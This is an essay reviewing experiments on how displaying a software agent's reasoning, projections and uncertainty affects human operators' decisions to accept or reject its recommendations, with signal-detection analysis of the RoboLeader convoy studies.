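# Does Showing Operators More Than an Agent's Reasoning Improve Their Decisions?

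## The operator's task and the four levels of transparency

Research on human-agent teaming looks at how people supervise machines that make their own plans. In a typical task, an operator sits at a computer and is responsible for several unmanned vehicles of different types. When a mission comes in, a software agent draws up two plans for carrying it out, recommending Plan A and offering Plan B as the alternative. The operator either accepts Plan A or rejects it in favor of Plan B. The recommendation is often but not always right, and nothing on the screen shows when it is wrong.

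*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports an experiment on this decision ("UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any type). *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes the procedure. Participants first watched the vehicles' positions and status and received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant to the task. They then received the mission and had to weigh the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each plan against what the commander wanted. All the supporting information the agent displayed was accurate, but its recommendation could be wrong.

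An agent can accurately report its reasons for a bad recommendation. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an agent that builds its plan around three constraints and an operator who knows, perhaps from an intelligence report the agent never received, that one of them no longer matters. The operator can spot the problem if the display lists the constraints, but may never realise that a better plan exists if it shows only the agent's plan.

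In this literature, an agent is software or a robot that forms plans or recommendations with some independence from its operator, the person who supervises it and decides whether to follow its advice. Bhaskara uses "autonomous" only for systems that can learn and direct their own behaviour, which makes them hard to predict, and "automation" for systems that follow preset rules to a fixed result. Most of the agents in these experiments were not autonomous by that standard. Researchers simulated the agents and scripted their displays, which let them vary the display while holding the advice constant.

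Transparency means information on the display about what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, treats it as a quality of the interface, namely how well it allows an operator to understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of those things, which is a state of the person. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) notes that researchers have not settled on one usage. The experiments vary what is on the screen, but an operator may not read it, so the difference has some practical importance.

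### Hits and correct rejections

An operator can go wrong in two ways, by following bad advice or by refusing good advice. Chen and colleagues classify the outcomes with terms from signal detection theory, a method for scoring yes-or-no judgements.

| | The agent's advice is right | The agent's advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Hit (proper use) | False alarm (misuse) |
| Operator rejects | Miss (disuse) | Correct rejection (proper disuse) |

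The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. Because the two rates have different denominators, one can change without the other. Chen and colleagues list another outcome, in which the operator overrides bad advice but replaces it with something equally bad. This cannot happen when there are only two plans and one of them is right.

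In the experiments by Wright and colleagues, an agent named RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy and was right 66% of the time. If it made 30 recommendations, about 20 would be right and 10 wrong. An operator who accepts 18 of the right ones and rejects 7 of the wrong ones has a hit rate of 90% and a correct rejection rate of 70%. An operator who accepts everything without looking has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero, but still ends up with the right route two-thirds of the time. A high hit rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a display has helped operators judge the recommendations.

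Chen and colleagues want transparent displays to raise both rates. Their aim is "calibrated" trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is. They say explicitly that they do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case, because seeing more of an unreliable agent's workings should make the operator trust it less.

Wright and colleagues place the operator's role at the fifth step of a ten-step scale of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. At the bottom of the scale the human does everything, and at the top the machine acts alone and ignores the human. At the fifth step, the system carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. A busy operator with a mostly reliable agent may start approving suggestions out of habit, which researchers call complacency. One hope is that transparency will keep the operator involved enough to notice when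 the agent is wrong.

### The SAT model

Most of this research takes its vocabulary from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. SAT divides what an agent might display into three levels. The idea of levels comes from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which deals with people's awareness of their surroundings in general.

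In Endsley's 1995 account, a person becomes aware of a situation in three stages, by perceiving its elements, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. Bhaskara illustrates this with a military pilot who perceives three enemy aircraft, comprehends what they seem to be trying to do from their location and closeness to one another, and projects how likely an attack is from the way such aircraft behave. The later stages depend on the earlier ones, so a pilot who has not seen the aircraft cannot predict their movements.

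The SAT model turns these stages of human awareness into requirements for a display:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. A dashed line on a map for a proposed route would be Level 1 information. It supports perception.
- Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account, such as fuel, terrain, risk and the trade-offs between alternatives. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which bigger icons stand for vehicles that will arrive sooner and more solid icons for vehicles with the right equipment. An operator could then see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. This supports comprehension.
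- Level 3 covers the agent's projection of the future: predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty about these. It supports the operator's own projection.

Chen and colleagues include several kinds of information in Level 3. These are projected outcomes, such as a forecast that a vehicle will arrive first; situational uncertainty, such as a note that nobody knows how fog will affect the vehicle's speed; confidence in the recommendation itself, such as an estimate that it has an 80% chance of being right; and the agent's general reliability. The agent's history of past performance appears on their lists for both Level 2 and Level 3. There is no obvious reason why these items should affect an operator in the same way. A favourable forecast is a reason to accept a plan, while a statement of uncertainty is more naturally a reason to stop and check it.

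The SAT levels need not build on each other as Endsley's do, a difference that later discussion tends to overlook. Chen and colleagues say that an interface may not require all of them, since "they are simply different aspects" of transparency. They suggest that under time pressure the operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, Levels 1 and 3, to make a good enough decision. The 2018 paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, also describes the levels as independent. But Bhaskara observed in 2017 that nobody had tested the suggestion about time pressure, and of the five studies in that review, those that included projections all showed them in addition to the reasoning.

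In the 2014 report, Chen and colleagues were also less confident about the value of additional information than the model might suggest. They expected workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, because the operator has more to read, though they thought an agent that calculated the chances of success for the operator could offset part of the increase. They cited an air traffic control experiment by Bass, Baumgart and Shepley (2013) in which graphical information about uncertainty in the environment helped people's judgements, but projected paths did not significantly improve accuracy.

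### Bhaskara's scale

By 2017 a few experiments had varied what an agent displayed, but they divided the information differently and used different names for their conditions. Bhaskara placed them on a common four-level scale. Low transparency shows only the basic plan. Medium adds the agent's reasoning. High adds one further kind of information, and very high adds two.

The display here uses messages from *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) to show how each step adds to the ones before it. That experiment used the same choice between Plan A and Plan B as Mercado and colleagues, with a different interface. Its conditions started at medium transparency, so the first step in the display is a reconstruction. The mission is to find a man near a military base.

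- Low: the display recommends Plan A, which sends an unmanned aircraft, Hawk, and a ground vehicle, Panther, and it marks their routes on the map.
- Medium: it adds that Hawk is the fastest aircraft, that Panther can avoid pedestrians, and that both search well where visibility is poor. A panel shows how heavily the agent weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage.
- High: it adds a forecast that Hawk will arrive first and that Panther will move quickly on the base road. The panel now also shows the projected success of each plan on the four factors.
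- Very high: it adds that the length of the search is unknown, and that the agent has assumed a quick find.

Each level gives the operator something different to check. At the low level, the operator can only compare the plan with their own knowledge of the vehicles and the mission. At the medium level, they can check whether the agent's priorities match the commander's. If the commander cares most about saving fuel and the agent has put most weight on time, Plan A may be the wrong choice even if the rest of the reasoning is sound. At the high level, the forecast saves the operator from working out the plan's consequences, although someone who has read that Hawk is the fastest aircraft might already guess that it will arrive first. The final level reveals an assumption behind the plan. An operator who has read a report that the man is well hidden would then have a reason to doubt the plan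 that the forecast could not have given them.

### What the five studies displayed

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, counting two papers on the RoboLeader work as one. Three are the two vehicle-planning experiments and RoboLeader. In the fourth, *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) simulated a small robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. Participants monitored the robot's display, watched for a target object, and answered questions about the robot when the simulation paused, but they did not accept or reject anything. In the fifth, *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, by Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015), the operator guided a team of soldiers through ten decision points, choosing one of three routes at each, and had to reach the end with enough energy left. In a second experiment,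 the team also had a robot with its own battery and fuel to manage.

Set out side by side, the conditions were as follows.

| Study | Operator's task | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Choose Plan A or Plan B | Basic plan | Adds reasoning: speed, coverage, capabilities, environment | Adds uncertainty, such as the unknown effect of fog on speed | No such condition |
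| Stowers and colleagues | Choose Plan A or Plan B | No such condition | Plan with reasoning and the weight of each factor | Adds projected success of each plan | Adds uncertainty and the agent's assumptions |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Monitor a robot and answer questions about it | Status, location, resources | Adds an icon for the robot's reasoning | Adds predicted outcome and resource use | Adds uncertainty about resource use and the location of hazards |
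| Wright and colleagues (RoboLeader) | Accept or reject a change of route | Notice that a change is recommended | Adds the reason, such as dense fog | Adds the time of the report behind the reason | No such condition |
| Wright and colleagues (route planning) | Choose one of three routes | Routes in red, yellow or green by difficulty | Adds energy and time figures for each route segment | Adds predicted resource use for the whole mission | No such condition |

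The information added in the "high" column differs between studies. It is projected outcomes in three of them, uncertainty in the study by Mercado and colleagues, and the age of a report in the RoboLeader study. Bhaskara classes the age of a report as additional reasoning. It tells the operator how out of date the agent's information might be, but it doesn't state any doubt the agent has, and the operator has to decide what follows. Two experiments can therefore both find that "high" transparency helped, or both find that it did nothing, even though they added different information.

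Some of the classifications are also debatable. In the route-planning study, Bhaskara counts the energy and time figures for each segment as the agent's reasoning. They are arguably small forecasts, since they estimate what a route will require before the soldiers walk it. If so, the step from medium to high transparency in that study extended an existing forecast rather than introducing one. Bhaskara lists only uncertainty for the top condition in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, but the 2018 paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describes that condition as projection information including uncertainty. The review's sample message, about fog and speed, fits the narrower description, but some doubt remains about whether any benefit in that condition came from showing uncertainty alone.

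Bhaskara also writes that all five studies had a low condition, but the review's own account of the results contradicts this for Stowers and colleagues, whose lowest condition already included the agent's reasoning. Their study is useful for testing what more information adds, because every comparison starts from an operator who can see why the agent prefers its plan.

As the review describes them, none of the five displays estimated how likely the recommendation was to be correct. The projected-success panel came closest, but it rated how each plan would perform on measures such as time and fuel. Confidence in the recommendation itself was left for later experiments.

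### The review's verdict

Bhaskara concluded that showing the agent's reasoning may improve operators' performance, but that also showing projected outcomes or uncertainty information "did not reliably improve their performance further". The one exception noted in the review was the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, where uncertainty information increased correct rejections beyond what the reasoning had achieved. In some of the other studies, the extra information appeared to make performance worse.

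Later experiments have to confirm or overturn this claim, and the evidence for it in 2017 was thin. Three of the five studies recorded whether operators accepted and rejected advice correctly. One of these, RoboLeader, added information that was neither a projection nor a statement of uncertainty. Of the other two, only the study by Stowers and colleagues tested how projected outcomes affected these decisions, and Bhaskara notes that their paper gave no statistics for its hit rates. Two studies tested how uncertainty information affected decisions, and the one with full results found a benefit. "Did not reliably improve" is a fair summary of this evidence, which does not establish that projections and uncertainty do not help.

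Three of the studies in Bhaskara's review asked participants to rate their workload, and none found that the ratings differed between levels of transparency. This is also a difficulty for the review's tentative explanation that too much information may overwhelm the operator.

Later studies often use "high transparency" differently, for the combination of reasoning, projected outcomes and uncertainty, which they compare with the plan alone. On Bhaskara's scale that combination is "very high", so the comparison skips the two levels in between. When operators do better with the combination, the reasoning alone could account for the entire gain.

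## What would count as a benefit beyond reasoning

When a display already shows an agent's plan and the reasons for it, the marginal benefit of adding something else is how much better operators decide with the addition than without it. Suppose operators choose correctly 70% of the time with only the plan, 80% with the reasoning as well, and 81% when a forecast is also added. The forecast accounts for only one of the 11 percentage points between the barest display and the fullest.

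Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure the value of an explanation by the same kind of subtraction and note that the result can be negative. The result also depends on what operators were already shown. A forecast may help operators who have seen only the plan but add nothing for those who could already infer the forecast from the reasoning.

Four patterns can follow the addition. The percentages here are invented, and stand for the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject.

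| Pattern | Plan only | Plan and reasoning | Plan, reasoning and one addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 48% | 60% | 65% |
| Plateau | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Reversal | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| Ceiling | 80% | 98% | 99% |

Even with diminishing returns, an addition that brings five more points may well be worth some space on the screen. If performance has already plateaued, the addition brings no benefit.

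*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sets out the standard argument that information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker, who is always free to ignore it. But real people may misinterpret it or give it too much or too little weight. So when accurate information makes decisions worse, the cause is how people use it or how it affects their use of everything else on the screen.

A score that barely moves may be at a ceiling rather than a plateau, in which case a harder set of missions might have revealed a gain. The ceiling can be well below 100% if some missions can't be settled from the information anyone has. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes full use of the available information, and compare people with that. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a similar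 benchmark. In one of its tasks, an AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total possible value, while the decisions people made with the AI's help carried only about 30%. Flat scores in a task like that would not mean that there was no more useful information to use.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

"How well operators decide" can mean several things. The simplest is accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. If *r* is the agent's reliability (the share of its recommendations that are correct), *H* the hit rate and *CR* the correct rejection rate, then

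accuracy = r·H + (1 − r)·CR

Signal detection theory adds two measures. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator some impression of how good it is, and that the operator accepts when the impression is strong enough. Correct recommendations make a better impression on average, but the two sets overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages. Response bias, c, is the position of the operator's threshold relative to the neutral point. With *F* = 1 − *CR*, the share of wrong recommendations accepted, the formulas are

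d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the operator can't tell good advice from bad. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice.

Take an invented experiment in which an addition to the reasoning raises hits from 85% to 87% and correct rejections from 60% to 75%.

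| Measure | Reasoning alone | Reasoning and the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, if the agent is right 62.5% of the time | 75.63% | 82.50% |
| Accuracy, if the agent is right 95% of the time | 83.75% | 86.40% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.39 | −0.23 |

Accuracy rises by about 6.9 points with the less reliable agent and about 2.7 with the more reliable one, even though operators get better at judging advice by exactly the same amount in both cases. The gains differ because most of the improvement is in catching bad advice, and the more reliable agent gives little of it. The smaller gain may still matter, because accuracy counts every mistake equally, and sending a vehicle on a bad mission may be far worse than needlessly choosing the backup plan.

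With the 95% agent, operators would score higher by accepting everything unread than by using either display. Guo and colleagues recommend comparing scores with this kind of baseline, the best score anyone could get while ignoring the information shown.

Accuracy can also rise without operators getting better at judging the advice. Suppose a more polished display only makes them more willing to say yes, so that hits rise from 85% to 91% and correct rejections fall from 60% to 48%. Sensitivity stays at 1.29, but accuracy rises by about 5 points with the 95% agent and falls by a little under one point with the 62.5% agent. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) warn in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the hit rate and the proportion of correct answers both mix sensitivity with bias, so a change in either measure could come from sensitivity or bias.

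Sensitivity is independent of bias only if the impressions made by good and bad advice both follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers can't test this, so researchers would need people to rate how sure they are. The formula also fails when an acceptance rate is 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. For example, an operator who rejects all five wrong recommendations has an infinite d′ if they accept at least one correct recommendation. One repair adds half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one case to the number of trials of each kind, which turns zero acceptances out of five into 0.5 out of six, or about 8%. When many operators have near-perfect scores, their d′ therefore partly reflects the number of trials and the choice of repair.

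Studies of this question are most useful when they report hits and correct rejections separately, along with d′ and c. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, uncertainty information hardly changed one rate and clearly raised the other, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show a plateau

If the difference between two displays is not statistically significant, that doesn't show that the addition did nothing, though researchers usually conclude that it does. Lakens (2017) explains why in *Equivalence Tests*. A *p* value above .05 means that the data would not be surprising if the true effect were zero, but they might be equally unsurprising if the effect were fairly large and the experiment too small to detect it.

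*Transparent systems, opaque results* provides an example, though it concerns trust rather than decisions. People who saw an automated aid's confidence rated their trust in it at 7.24 out of 10, compared with 8.10 for people who did not see it. The difference among the 42 people compared was not significant (*p* = .23), and the paper concludes that the confidence display had no effect on trust. However, the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 2.3 points to a rise of about half a point, so the result is consistent with no effect but also with a substantial loss of trust.

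An equivalence test is more useful because it can show that an effect is too small to matter in practice. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect worth caring about, say five percentage points in correct rejections, then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss that large. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between −5 and +5 percentage points. A designer who only wants to know whether an addition is worth including could test against the upper limit alone.

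An effect can then be different from zero, equivalent to zero, both or neither. It is both when it is real but too small to matter. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of product reviews with help from a machine-learning model. For book reviews, one kind of explanation changed accuracy by 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 1.4, which is good evidence against a gain of two points or more. For beer reviews, the same kind of explanation lowered accuracy by 2 points, with an interval from −3 to −1, a reliable loss that falls within a five-point margin.

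Such precision requires many participants. According to Lakens, an experiment with two separate groups needs about 70 people in each for an 80% chance of ruling out effects of half a standard deviation, and 191 in each for three-tenths, assuming the true effect is zero. If the same people use both displays, the experiment needs about half as many people in total as one of those groups, but the effect is then measured in standard deviations of the differences between each person's results with the two displays.

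To show diminishing returns, researchers have to test the difference between the gains. Suppose reasoning raises correct rejections by 8 points, with an interval from 1 to 15, and a forecast adds another 6, with an interval from −1 to 13. Only the first gain is significant, but the two are nearly the same size, so these results don't show that the benefit levels off after the reasoning.

### Situation awareness, trust, usability and workload

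Many transparency experiments measure these four things, and researchers have good reasons to care about them. None of them is decision performance.

Situation awareness is the best candidate for a proxy for decision quality, since an operator who understands what is going on should choose better. But in a meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, Bakdash (2021) found an average correlation of only 0.26 with task performance, so either measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. The plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, is somewhat more encouraging and describes the association as moderate. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a display that raises awareness also improves decisions. Also, if the screen shows the predicted outcome and the researcher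 asks what it is, a correct answer may show only that the participant read the screen.

Trust is an attitude, distinct from the act of accepting advice. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found higher correlations between trust and compliance, 0.67 without the confidence display and 0.59 with it. When trust does lead people to accept more advice, they may accept more of the bad advice along with the good. That would change c, their overall tendency to accept advice, but not necessarily d′, their ability to tell good advice from bad.

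In the RoboLeader experiments on convoy routes, as Bhaskara reports them, operators who saw the agent's reasoning but not the time of the report wrongly accepted fewer recommendations than those who saw both or those who saw only the recommendation. They also gave the lowest ratings for trust and usability, so a designer who relied on ratings would have rejected the display that led to the fewest wrong acceptances.

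Usability ratings record what people think of an interface, including how pleasant it is. Workload is the effort that deciding takes. A display that reduced workload without changing accuracy would still be an improvement, but it wouldn't be evidence of better decisions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, treats its outcomes separately, partly because improving one can worsen another. Keeping track of what an agent is doing may use up the mental capacity that the task requires.

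### The flaw in cumulative designs

In most of these experiments, each display level includes everything in the level below. This suits a designer who is deciding how much to show, but it makes the results hard to interpret, because the type of information, the amount of it and the look of the display all change at each step. For example, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret displays from an autonomous collision-avoidance system, using four levels of transparency that varied both the amount and the type of information.

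When Stowers and colleagues added uncertainty to a display that already showed reasoning and projections, operators got both a new kind of information and more text to read, so any change in their decisions could have come from either. The longer text might have improved decisions by slowing operators down enough to think, or worsened them by adding reading and clutter.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model's prediction improved accuracy by 10 points (interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words improved it by 7 points (interval 3 to 10). Much of the explanation's apparent benefit may therefore have come from highlighting any words at all.

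The order in which information is added also matters. If the reasoning and the forecast largely overlap, whichever comes second will look useless. In the studies that Bhaskara reviewed, the forecast always came second.

A factorial design would show or hide each kind of information independently, so that researchers could measure their effects separately. If the plan is always visible, varying reasoning, projections and uncertainty gives eight displays (2 × 2 × 2), and adding confidence ratings would give sixteen. Researchers could then compare how much projections help with and without the reasoning. Projections that help only when the reasoning is hidden are probably redundant when operators can see the reasoning. If they help only when the reasoning is shown, operators need it to make use of them.

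Switching information on and off still changes the amount on the screen, so some displays would need true but irrelevant material of the same length, such as the date of a vehicle's last service. Presenting the same facts as text to some operators and as graphics to others would show how much the format matters. Some combinations make no sense, since a display can't include the uncertainty of a forecast it doesn't show, though it can include a note that the effect of fog is unknown.

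The full version would require a lot of resources, but testing what helps beyond reasoning requires only four displays: reasoning alone, reasoning with projections, reasoning with uncertainty, and all three. Stowers and colleagues included all but reasoning with uncertainty. Adding it would have let them estimate the effect of projections with and without uncertainty, and the effect of uncertainty with and without projections.

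### An experiment that showed the levels singly

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) tested the levels of transparency separately instead of adding each to the ones below it. The 180 participants, recruited online, played a game in which they shot down missiles heading for cities and ignored those that would miss. A simulated agent could aim on the player's behalf and was right 80% of the time, and players could take over the controls. Each group of 30 had one of six visual aids, two each for plans, reasoning and projections (SAT Levels 1, 2 and 3). Everyone played first without help, then with the agent alone, the visual aid alone and both together, in varying order.

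The table gives the results for the visual aid without the aiming agent, as changes in percentage points from the unaided session.

| SAT level | What the visual aid showed | Share of threatening missiles hit | Share of hits that were on threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shapes marking threats and non-threats | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | Numbers giving the order of priority | +4 | +5 |
| 2 | Squares sized by the agent's priorities | +7 | +1 |
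| 2 | The missiles' paths | +3 | +5 |
| 3 | The agent's planned sequence of targets | −9 | −1 |
| 3 | A graph of the team's performance and its trend | 0 | +2 |

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that Level 1 displays were best for performance, Level 2 displays raised trust, and Level 3 displays brought "no clear improvements". Workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the visual aids. Participants always did the unaided session first, so practice may have inflated all the gains, though this shouldn't affect comparisons between groups.

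The conclusion about levels looks too strong for these numbers. The two Level 1 displays differ by five or six points, as much as many of the differences between levels, and the two Level 3 displays differ by nine points in threats hit. Each level also had its own graphics, so the effect of the kind of information can't be separated from the effect of how it looked. The labels are doubtful too. A missile's path counts as Level 2, but it shows where the missile will land, which is arguably a projection. The performance graph mostly shows how the team is doing now, yet it counts as Level 3. Reclassifying those two displays would change the conclusion about projections. The paper also contradicts itself on its other main question, stating in one place that displays which direct the player worked better overall and in another that displays which inform the player did.

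More importantly for this question, no group saw reasoning and projections together. The experiment compares the effects of each kind of display by itself in a fast game. It doesn't test what a projection adds for an operator who can already see the agent's reasons and is deciding whether to accept a plan.

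## How much the agent's reasoning helps, and what more detail adds

Judging what a forecast or a confidence rating adds to an agent's reasoning requires knowing how much the reasoning helps by itself. Reviews of many experiments mostly favour transparency, but they group reasoning with everything else a display might show. The two RoboLeader experiments on convoy routes are more informative here because they tested the agent's reasoning separately from one further detail.

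### What the reviews found

The 2022 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, covers 17 experiments on safety-critical work such as flying drones, directing air traffic and running a nuclear plant. In six of them, operators responded to an agent's proposals, the task most relevant here. Three of these six found that operators with more transparency accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, and one found no effect on accuracy. Responses were faster with more transparency in two experiments, slower in one and no different in another. None of the six found any change in workload.

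This is a fairly good record, though it is a count of results and doesn't give their average size. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the results because some papers reported few statistics or none. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments tested people who don't do the job in real life, typically students. It is also unclear why airline pilots who saw more of a flight planner's workings checked its proposed diversions less. The display may have saved them work, or they may have stopped being careful.

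The review provides little evidence about reasoning in particular, because all 17 experiments used cumulative designs. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that operators do better when an agent presents proposals and states its reasons. That is plausible, but they leave it to future work to determine which types of information are valuable.

One group of experiments in the review, which Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear operators, suggests that more detail can worsen performance. In the first two experiments, operators responded faster and reported less workload when the displays showed what individual automated components were doing. In a third, an agent ran the whole plant, and extra displays showed its alerts, its past and current activities and the actions it would take. Operators with these displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information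 than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. The third experiment also used a different type of agent from the first two, so the amount of detail may not have been the cause.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens estimates the size of the effects. Short (2026) gives the main results in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis that Wickens co-advised.

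| Effect of transparency on | Overall | Routine tasks | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

These appear to be differences in standard deviations. If so, the overall reduction in errors is very large, since the average person with transparency would make fewer errors than about 84% of people without it. When the automation failed, the reduction was less than half as large and dependence rose most. Facing a wrong recommendation is much like facing an automation failure, so the overall figure probably overstates how well transparency helps people catch bad advice.

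The meta-analysis doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. According to Short, transparency can be an explanation of how a system works, a confidence rating or the raw data behind a prediction. The overall figures also combine experiments that introduced transparency with experiments that increased it. In Short's own experiments, people decided whether to close a school because of snow, and transparency meant showing them raw data alongside the forecast.

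Another, less favourable paper, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. That is not evidence of no effect, and the results seem to vary a lot. The summary of Rajabiyazdi's talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, adds that different ways of implementing transparency have led to contradictory results even in similar settings. An average across such different displays is a poor baseline for judging what showing a forecast adds to showing the agent's reasoning.

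### The first convoy experiment

Wright and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 people each, recruited through a university and about 21 years old on average. Each participant supervised a convoy of one manned and two unmanned vehicles on three missions of about half an hour each. RoboLeader recommended a route change six times per mission. Of these 18 recommendations, 12 were right and 6 were wrong.

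Icons on the map marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as a bomb or dense fog. Messages from a commander said whether a hazard was real or had cleared, and the operator needed to reject a detour if the original route was now safe. Operators who kept track of these messages could choose correctly without the agent, but this was not easy because the messages were mixed with others meant for different units. Participants also had to look for hostile figures on camera feeds and answer 18 questions about the situation in each mission. The session lasted about three and a half hours, including training, and Wright and colleagues excluded three people from the first experiment because they fell asleep.

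The researchers assigned 20 people to each of three displays. In the simplest, the agent, RoboLeader, recommended a change of route without giving a reason. The second display also named the hazard, as in "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" (an improvised explosive device). The fullest display added when the agent had received the information, such as an hour earlier.

| First experiment | No reason | Reason | Reason and time of report |
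|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Sensitivity (d′), estimated | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Response bias (c), estimated | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The estimates of d′ and c are approximate and come from the group averages. Wright and colleagues' tables are not always consistent, so the other figures here come from the results they report for each experiment.

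Operators who saw a reason rejected 81% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those who did not. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from 0.9 to 3.3 fewer wrongful acceptances out of six, so there is a clear benefit, but its size is uncertain. Wright and colleagues note that Mercado and colleagues found a similar gain from reasoning in their vehicle-planning experiment. Seeing a reason made operators less inclined to accept advice in general, but it also made them better at telling good advice from bad.

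Adding the time of the report brought the correct rejection rate back to 56%, cancelling about 70% of the gain. The interval for this loss runs from 0.3 to 2.7 more wrongful acceptances. The differences were less clear in total correct decisions, which include the 12 cases where the agent was right. The gain from the reason narrowly missed significance (*p* = .053), and the drop from adding the time was not significant.

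The hazard was already on the map, so the reason gave operators no new information. Its value may have been in naming the hazard at the moment of decision. An operator who vaguely remembered a message about fog lifting could then see that the message applied to this recommendation.

### The second convoy experiment

In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the route that RoboLeader proposed, so operators knew more about the choice before the agent explained anything. The explanations were also longer, listing every hazard and how heavily the agent had weighted it, for instance high for a possible bomb, medium for a sniper and low for fog. The most detailed display also gave the time each hazard was reported.

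| Second experiment | No reason | Reason | Reason and time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.20 | 13.30 | 13.40 |
| Sensitivity (d′), estimated | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response bias (c), estimated | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

None of the differences in decisions was significant. The correct rejection rate was 83% without a reason and 85% with one. The interval for the reason's effect runs from 0.6 more wrongful acceptances to 0.8 fewer. It doesn't overlap with the interval from the first experiment, so the reason's smaller benefit here is unlikely to be due to chance.

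Wright and colleagues argue that operators who know more about their surroundings are less complacent, even when they can't see the agent's reasoning. Without a reason, operators wrongly accepted 3.25 recommendations in the first experiment and only 1.00 in the second. However, they also rejected 3.75 good recommendations in the second experiment, compared with 0.85 in the first. The estimated d′ is almost the same for these two groups, while c shifts from a strong bias towards accepting to a slight bias towards rejecting. The extra icons seem mainly to have made operators warier of detours, and hardly any better at judging them. Participants in the first experiment knew only what the researchers had told them about the detour, that it was at least as safe as the original route, whereas those in the second could see hazards on it.

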